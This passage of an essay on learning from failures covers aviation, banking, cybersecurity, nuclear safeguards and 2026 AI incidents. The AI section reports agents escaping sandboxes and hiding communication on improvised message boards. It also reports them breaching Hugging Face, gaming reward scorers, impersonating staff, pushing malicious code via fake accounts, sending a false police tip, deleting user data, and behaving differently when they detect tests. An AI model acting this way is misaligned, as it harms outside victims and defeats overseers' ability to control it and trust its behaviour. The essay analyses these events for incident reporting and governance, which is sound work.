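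Flying has become far safer in the same period. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculates that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). The airline association IATA (2026) reports that the five-year average improved over the past decade from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million. Eight fatal accidents still killed 394 people on board in 2025.

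Shared lessons can't be credited with all of this improvement. Barnett mentions collision-avoidance equipment, training and the work of regulators, but does not try to separate their effects. Some of the equipment may be a response to accidents, while other improvements would probably have come anyway as engineers built better aircraft. Barnett also finds that passengers in the group of countries with the worst record were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group, although the same accident reports were in principle available to all of the countries.

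IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the investigation reports they owed for accidents between 2019 and 2023. Africa completed 19% and also had by far the highest accident rate. In other regions, however, report completion and accident rates showed little relationship. The former Soviet states completed the largest share of their reports, at 81%, but had the second-highest accident rate. Airlines in North Asia had the lowest accident rate, although governments there completed only 67% of their reports. A region that conducts few investigations can still benefit from those conducted elsewhere.

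Lessons can fail to spread even within one well-equipped country. On 29 January 2025, for example, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FLYING Magazine reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and airliners at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. The records were held in several FAA and industry systems, and the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that nobody analysed them together in a way that led to changes.

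Some people did recognise the danger. After an airliner had to abandon a landing because a helicopter was within 200 feet, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did not do so, as Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts. The army had its own blind spot, since it did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in reporting systems, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American accidents.)

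Controllers also routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board's chairwoman presented its finding that controllers had more trouble noticing when this was going wrong because it had worked so often.

The system had collected thousands of warnings, but the FAA made the obvious change, closing part of the route, only after people had died in the crash. The board made 50 recommendations. In July 2026 Homendy credited Congress with progress but complained that many serious gaps remained (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

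### Why defenders share too little

A company whose computers are broken into suffers the damage and embarrassment and pays for the investigation, but anyone who runs the same software can use the lesson for free. Suppose a thorough public investigation would cost the victim $100,000 and save $1,000 at each of 1,000 companies, including the victim. The total saving would exceed the cost by $900,000. But the victim would save only $1,000 itself, so it will probably fix the flaw without disclosing the break-in.

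The same free riding affects deliberate trials. Economists study it with models of strategic experimentation, such as the one in Keller, Rady and Cripps's *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005). Each player divides time between a safe option with a known return and a risky option that may be good or worthless. If the risky option is good, using it eventually produces a success. All the players see each other's results. The longer they try the risky option without a success, the more they doubt it, and eventually they give up on it.

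In the model, each player would rather let the others run the trials. They give up at the same level of doubt as a single player would, so 50 players do no more experimenting in total than one. If they cooperated, they would persist longer than one player alone, because a success would benefit them all. Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) uses a related model in which a player may experiment a little more to encourage others to join in, but the total is still less than would be best for the group.

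These models fit some kinds of learning better than others. Companies do not choose to have break-ins, so free riding will not reduce the number of failures, and may increase it if each company waits for others to test a new defence. Free riding mainly reduces the number of failures that anyone investigates and reports. A central regime that owned every site would gain the full value of each lesson, so it would have no reason to free ride. However, it would also bear all the embarrassment of a failure, and could hide one more easily than 1,000 companies could.

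NASA's system addresses free riding by offering people who report some protection from punishment. But according to AOPA, about 42% of its reports involve no broken rule, so the people who file them don't need that protection. Pilots seem to report partly because they want flying to be safe, and perhaps because they will be on board. Software companies may have less of that motive. Shostack + Friends Blog argues that cybersecurity should copy NASA's system of confidential reports and anonymous publication. In AI, the incidents of 2026 have already led to new reporting rules.

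### Banks that failed by the thousand

Banking in the 1930s is hard to reconcile with the idea that many small failures produce safety. In 1929 the United States had about 25,000 banks, many with a single office because state laws restricted branches. Canada had about ten large banks with branches nationwide. More than 5,000 American banks, most of them small and rural, had already failed during the 1920s, and about 9,000 more suspended business between 1930 and 1933. No Canadian bank failed in those years. Friedman and Schwartz discuss this contrast in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963).

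The American bank failures were frequent, and everyone in town knew about them, so the first two premises of the argument from learning held, but the third did not. A banker in a wheat county could see from a neighbour's failure that depending on wheat farmers was dangerous, but had few other people to lend to. Branches in other regions would have spread the risk, but many small bankers opposed branching because they did not want large competitors in their towns.

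Depositors, however, learned quickly. When a nearby bank failed, they withdrew their money from their own banks. This was sensible for each family, but it forced banks to sell loans and bonds in a hurry, which lowered prices and weakened other banks. As depositors in more towns learned to do this, the whole system became more fragile.

Canada is an imperfect example of central control, however, because its banks were private competitors and it had no central bank until 1935. The banks may also have been weaker than their survival suggests. In *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922–1940* (1993), Kryzanowski and Roberts argue that most of them would have been insolvent if they had valued their assets at market prices, and that depositors stayed calm because they expected the government to help. Canada also went through a severe depression even though its banks stayed open.

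Congress introduced federal deposit insurance only after a national banking collapse. Thousands of smaller failures before it had not led to this reform. The insurance began in 1934 and gave depositors much less reason to rush to withdraw their money. Fewer than 100 banks failed each year for the rest of the decade.

### Attackers learn too

In security, failures help defenders overall only if defenders learn more from them than attackers do. Hackers can read a published report on a failure and change tactics, unlike a hazard such as bad weather, which does not change in response to a report.

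In software, AI now finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before.

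The steady share is still worrying because it implies that attackers used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025 if the same share applied to that whole year. The share should have fallen if AI were mostly finding obscure flaws that attackers would ignore. But attackers had probably been using many of these flaws for years before anyone recorded them, and defenders can repair them only now that they know about them.

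AI is finding software flaws faster than people are fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4% were fixed. The real share may be higher, because some reports were presumably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it. Even so, maintainers had been told about thousands of flaws, and those reports had not yet made anyone safer. Many maintainers are volunteers, and faster discovery does not give them more time for repairs.

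Users also have to install a repair before attackers can use it to build an attack. Attackers can often work out what was wrong by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program and half of them install a fix within a week. Most hospitals will be safe in time if attackers need a month to build a working attack, but nearly all will still be exposed if AI lets attackers build one in a day.

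Defenders faced this race in October 2026, after security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026), but word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

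By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders seem to have stayed ahead during those first days, partly because one group of developers could write a fix for everyone and large sites were willing to restrict their own services for a while.

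It is hard to say in general whether attackers or defenders learn more. An attacker can fail hundreds of times with few consequences and usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, whereas the victim may not notice for months. But criminals also hide their best methods from each other, and once they use a method widely, defenders can discover it and permanently fix the flaw it exploits. A defender with the source code can fix a flaw in every copy, and the attacker's knowledge of it becomes less useful as the fix spreads.

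If attackers do learn more, frequent bounded failures could raise the terminal hazard. Thieves who practise on badly protected schools become more skilled, and they may later use those skills against a laboratory that holds a dangerous model. Central control of the most dangerous models would leave thieves with fewer such laboratories to attack, but they could still practise on everyone else.

### Failing separately and learning jointly

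Defenders do best when one defender's failure doesn't cause others to fail and all of them can learn from it. Aviation comes close to this. When one airline has a crash, the others keep flying, and all of them can read the investigators' findings. American banks in the 1930s were in nearly the opposite position, because one bank's failure could bring down others and each banker was left to draw conclusions alone.

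As with Ethereum in 2016, defenders who share a weakness can share a repair but can also fail together. This is usually a manageable risk for airlines, because a weak part in a type of aircraft will break on different planes at different times, and a regulator can ground the rest after the first accident. A flaw in PHP is more dangerous because an attacker can exploit it on thousands of sites in one night. Defenders against deliberate attack therefore need to notice the first failure and pass on the repair before the attacker reaches the others. They can't do this if attackers save a flaw for a single large strike, because there is no earlier failure to learn from.

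Sharing lessons also requires some central institutions. Airlines would learn much less from each other without public investigators, NASA's database and regulators who can order repairs, though none of these decides who may own an aircraft. Defenders who each control their own AI systems could likewise share an investigator without giving up that control. A central regime could copy the variety of a distributed one by running ten sites with different guards and software, and having one office investigate every break-in.

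## What the AI incidents of 2026 revealed and changed

The AI incidents of 2026 test the first two premises of the argument from learning: that failures under distributed defence are frequent and bounded, and that people notice and report them. Most of the incidents involved agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, and most happened while developers or evaluators were testing the models.

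### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

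Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a freely downloadable Chinese model, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* recounts. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating an alarm on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public a day later.

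OpenAI had been getting warnings for two months. In May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to the board but advised that the test could continue. The store crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, closed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The following day, agents found a new way to exchange messages.

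According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered. People at the company had noticed the small failures, but this information did not reach the colleagues who could have drawn the lesson.

The agents may have learned more from these failures than the staff did. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had increased over the training runs and that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent, for example, broke into the place where the correct answer was stored, copied the answer and received the reward for solving the task. A bounded failure during training can therefore make the next one more likely if nobody notices it in time.

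### What the investigators could and could not establish

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

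The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI never set up such a check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the failures during training in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or the repairs OpenAI was planning. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This model had taken part in the attack, and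 the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it mentioned every important removal. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. But an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next case is in a weaker position than a public crash investigator.

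The report therefore explains well what the agents did during one week, but it does not establish why the models were so ready to do it. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would remove the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has given its own answers to these questions, but no outsider with comparable access has checked them.

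### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model mainly responsible. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, remained available to the public. OpenAI also disabled the test and removed the software store from its research environment. In its August report, OpenAI set out plans for stronger containment, closer monitoring, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents.

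OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a week later the company was still holding back its next model, Astra. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

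Two months of repairs did not prevent another unwanted connection to the internet in September, but OpenAI took the failure much more seriously than it had taken the one in June. In June the staff on call let a test continue after they found agents using a forbidden message board, while in September the company stopped its most valuable work for 11 days.

People disagree about how much we can infer about the future from the breach. OpenAI's report describes it as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It also says that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. However, several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes that other companies' agents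 have done the same. This makes the breach look less like an outlier. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one.

### Searching the old records

The breach led developers to look for failures they had missed. OpenAI and outside experts reviewed logs from earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report carried by Calcalist. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents.

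In August, collecting records to share with METR led Anthropic's staff to realise that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had affected a real organisation and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

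All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These bounded failures had an obvious shared cause, and a single repair could prevent all of them.

Outsiders discovered or forced the disclosure of several other cases. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks.

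*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two more examples. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

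Anthropic's October disclosures concerned less serious behaviour. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, but the page failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

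In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. After these cases, the company restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

These cases are only a small part of the total. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). These included failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards. Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour.

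The figure is less surprising given how many tests developers run. A company that runs a million tests and finds a problem in 2% of them will have 20,000 incidents. In one set of tests, for example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, although Anthropic had designed the tasks to be unsolvable without escaping.

The public record is far smaller. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, added 148 incidents for May, June and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The two counts are not directly comparable, because the database covers all kinds of AI and would not include a failed escape that nobody outside the company knew about. Such gaps are also the problem for the second premise, because developers may have a great deal of information about failures that other defenders could use, but nearly all of it is in private logs.

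### Two organisations that reported on each other

In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave leading AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, for answers that did not exist. They tried to get into hidden parts of the site and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory Labs twice redirected them to a local copy of the site, but both times they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

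Trajectory Labs and Epoch each published a report, although nobody was hurt and no regulator required one. Trajectory Labs admitted that its supervision had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that each organisation was candid because it could be sure the other would publish.

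This is plausible, and it would also help explain the breach of Hugging Face, which the victim was the first to announce. When a failure harms an outsider, the developer cannot control what the victim says about it, whereas a failure inside a laboratory may have no witness outside the company. The argument is weaker where the victim doesn't notice anything, as with the break-in that Anthropic found after seven months, or doesn't know whose agent was responsible.

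The Trajectory Labs case also repeats a pattern. Agents with impossible or broken tasks were involved at OpenAI in May and July, at the State Department's website, and again in October. OpenAI had named impossible tasks as a cause in its August report. Trajectory Labs set one on purpose to see how agents would misbehave, so it needed to learn to keep such tests away from other people's websites. That lesson was already public, but nobody was responsible for making every evaluator apply it.

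### A replay with two explanations

The UK's AISI also had a failure, which it investigated unusually thoroughly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test on 28 July. The team stopped the test and contained the incident within about an hour, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The 19 unauthorized actions involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

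The worst incident involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's hacking safeguards. It no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

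AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but gave bad reasons for this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

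Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training has improved the models or they behave well because they recognise the test.

The difference matters a great deal in ordinary use. Suppose an old model attacks in 40% of test runs and a new one in only 10%. If the training worked, the new model is also safer in ordinary use. But if it recognises the test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, all its attacks come from the other 20%. It then attacks in half of the runs it takes to be real, compared with the old model's 40%.

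The replay cannot fully separate these explanations. Researchers could look only at runs in which a model does not mention being tested, but a model might recognise a test without saying so. Mythos 5 adds a further difficulty because it used the belief that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them, while the newer models expressed similar suspicions and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. This advice is sensible, but it does not help evaluators interpret good behaviour, which developers would cite as proof that a repair had worked.

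AISI noticed its failure, stopped it within about an hour, published an account of it and reproduced it under controlled conditions, but still does not know whether later models are safer. Records of how agents behave in ordinary use would help to settle this, because ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

### Who had to report what

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary reports, outside researchers and journalists. California, the European Union and other governments have reporting rules, but they are poorly suited to these incidents.

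| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
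| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force, with an investigation of OpenAI open |
| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving any AI company's models | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| Guidance from three US federal agencies | Loss of control over an agent, and near misses | None | Voluntary |

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI. California's SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach hurt nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.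 Agents that tried to falsify their own records arguably came close to this. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the standard. The New York and Illinois laws will speed up reporting, but they will cover the same few events.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says that security breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding. GovAI points out that the Act does not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with each other.

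No US federal law clearly requires developers to report an escape. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, declared that immediate reporting was "not optional" for any company. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how the government would enforce this. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

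The voluntary federal guidance fits the events of 2026 much better. It covers any case in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such a case. Under this definition, OpenAI's staff would have had early warnings to report in May or June. The binding rules, however, mostly apply only after someone has been hurt.

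### What GovAI proposes

GovAI's brief, published in September, recommends seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules.

1. Developers should have to report near misses. OpenAI's June alarm would be a natural example.
2. The rules should cover models during training, testing and internal use, which is where most of the known incidents happened.
3. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses should lead to an independent investigation. METR could investigate the breach only because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI chose the dates.
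4. People should be able to tell more reliably whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing that the intruders came from OpenAI.
5. The law should specify which records developers must keep. Most of METR's transcripts lacked some of the agents' activity.
6. Regulators should try out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports.
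7. Developers should have to plan repairs, someone should check that they make them, and the lessons should reach the rest of the industry.

The safe harbour is probably the hardest of these to get right. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. OpenAI wrote in its August report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. California sued the company over the breach on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

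A rule like the one that protects pilots who report to NASA could protect developers that promptly report near misses, while leaving them liable for real damage. It would have covered the alarm in June but not the attack in July. Developers would still have some incentive to prevent harm, but they might be tempted to call serious incidents near misses.

### Whose failures get counted

The first premise holds for AI in one respect, since failures were frequent and people have so far been able to recover from them. But the failures came mostly from four companies' models rather than from thousands of scattered defenders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta supplied the models in nearly all the known cases, and each controls its own models centrally. They had many failures because they ran an enormous number of agents, and Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because they were its own.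 A single licensed project that ran as many agents would probably have as many failures to study, with all the logs in one place.

A single project might still be worse at finding its failures. Several of these incidents came to light because Hugging Face, the Nightingale Collective or a newspaper was free to publish without a developer's permission. One company's disclosure also led others to search their records. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked real systems. A single project would have no competitors to prompt such a search. If it also cut its models off from the internet, as OpenAI has now done in frontier training, it would prevent many of the accidents described here, but outsiders would rarely see the rest, and the project would depend almost entirely on its own staff to notice them.

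The failures of widely used agents may be the least recorded. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that by early 2026 people had released and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. About half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those had abilities such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a freely available model running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

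When people use a company's model over the internet, the company can see some of what goes wrong. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records one such case, in which a released model deleted users' files and entire business databases without consent. But with an open model, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no logs to search. A small company whose database disappears might blame its own staff, and even if it identified the cause, it would have little reason to tell anyone.

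Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law will miss many such failures, because it determines which models it covers by how much money and computing power went into training them. A cheap model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They would collect reports from the developer and everyone involved in deploying the agent. They also want to make reporting less burdensome and set common standards for what a report contains.

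The best records of the 2026 incidents come from a few large companies and a government institute. This fits poorly with the argument from learning, which implies that open models and independently run agents should have the greatest observability advantage because they are the most distributed part of AI. How visible failures are depends on reporting as well as on who controls the models. Distributed defenders may well have more failures than anyone else, but a hospital can't learn from a deleted database at an accounting firm if the firm never reports it.

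## How a central regime can find its faults before a catastrophe

The operators of a central regime can learn about its faults before a catastrophe by studying partial failures and near misses, attacking their own safeguards, holding drills, inviting auditors and trying out the regime on a small scale. This is a reason to doubt the fifth premise of the argument from learning, which is that a central regime cannot get comparable information before it fails.

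How much a central regime learns from a fault depends on the kind of fault. In theft, an outsider or a spy copies a dangerous model, and in abuse, people with legitimate access use a model for their own purposes. Capture is worse than either, because a group gains control of the regime itself and nobody can remove that group.

### Inspectors at the wrong buildings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Governments keep the material, so the IAEA is only partly comparable to a single licensed AI project, but it is one central body that checks most of the world's states.

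In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared sites. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) reports that some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Inspectors could go only to certain points in the declared facilities and knew little about the rest of the country. They were checking whether Iraq had diverted declared material, but Iraq was mostly using plants it had never declared, so more visits of the same kind would probably not have helped.

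Iraq's nuclear programme came to light in 1991, after the country had invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War. The United Nations Security Council then gave inspectors access to any place and any person at any time. IAEA's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) reports that they made more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years. David Fischer, a historian of the agency quoted there, considers it an open question whether anyone would have detected the programme otherwise, even after its large enrichment plants went into full production.

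The agency learned from this. By early 1992 its board had reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections and agreed to give it more information, and the Security Council had promised to act on violations. From 1995 inspectors could arrive without notice at key points and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. The Additional Protocol of May 1997 requires states that accept it to declare much more about their nuclear activities and open many more places to inspectors. These changes took six years from the discovery, and the protocol doesn't bind states that decline to sign it.

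Some of the reforms produced results early. In 1992 inspectors in North Korea found that the plutonium they were shown did not match the waste, and concluded that the government had understated how much it had separated. Inspectors had become better at finding violations, but they could not make a government correct them. North Korea refused a special inspection, and five years later the agency still did not fully understand the country's programme.

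Iraq is therefore a good counterexample to a strong version of the fifth premise. A central regime failed seriously before a catastrophe, survived the failure and improved. But it found the failure only because of a war unrelated to its inspections, and because the Security Council could force Iraq to give inspectors access.

### An accident that outsiders could not interpret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly built up a biological weapons programme. Much of it was under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people.

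The programme had a bounded failure that should have been informative. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. The American government suspected a violation, but several respected scientists outside the Soviet Union found the official story plausible.

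The evidence survived partly because two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that lay downwind of the laboratory on a single day. They published this in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

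People inside the programme presumably knew the cause within days and could improve their filters. So the accident may have made an illegal programme safer to run, while the treaty's supporters learned very little from it.

This case supports the fifth premise for a regime that has rules but does not check them. But it reflects no better on distributed defence, because many governments were watching the Soviet Union independently, each with its own intelligence service and good reasons to worry, and they still could not establish what had happened.

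### Near misses under one command

A central regime that records its own near misses should be better able to find its faults before a catastrophe. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined one such regime, the American military's control of nuclear weapons, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which is based largely on declassified documents. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but Sagan still found a long series of near accidents.

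A false alarm happened on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real launch. Commanders learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred.

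In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared as a massive Soviet attack, much the same fault as 17 years earlier. The military then built a separate site for such tests. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. The command checked its communication lines by constantly sending test messages with a zero where the number of incoming missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

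All three alarms involved tests or training, so a regime that rehearses on its live systems can create the danger it is preparing for. AI developers found the same in 2026, when most of the known incidents began in tests.

Sagan gives organisational reasons why the lessons were lost. The causes of a near miss were often ambiguous, so officers could take the incident as proof that the safeguards worked. Units had reason to play down errors they might be blamed for. Secrecy kept people in one part of the organisation from hearing about mistakes in another.

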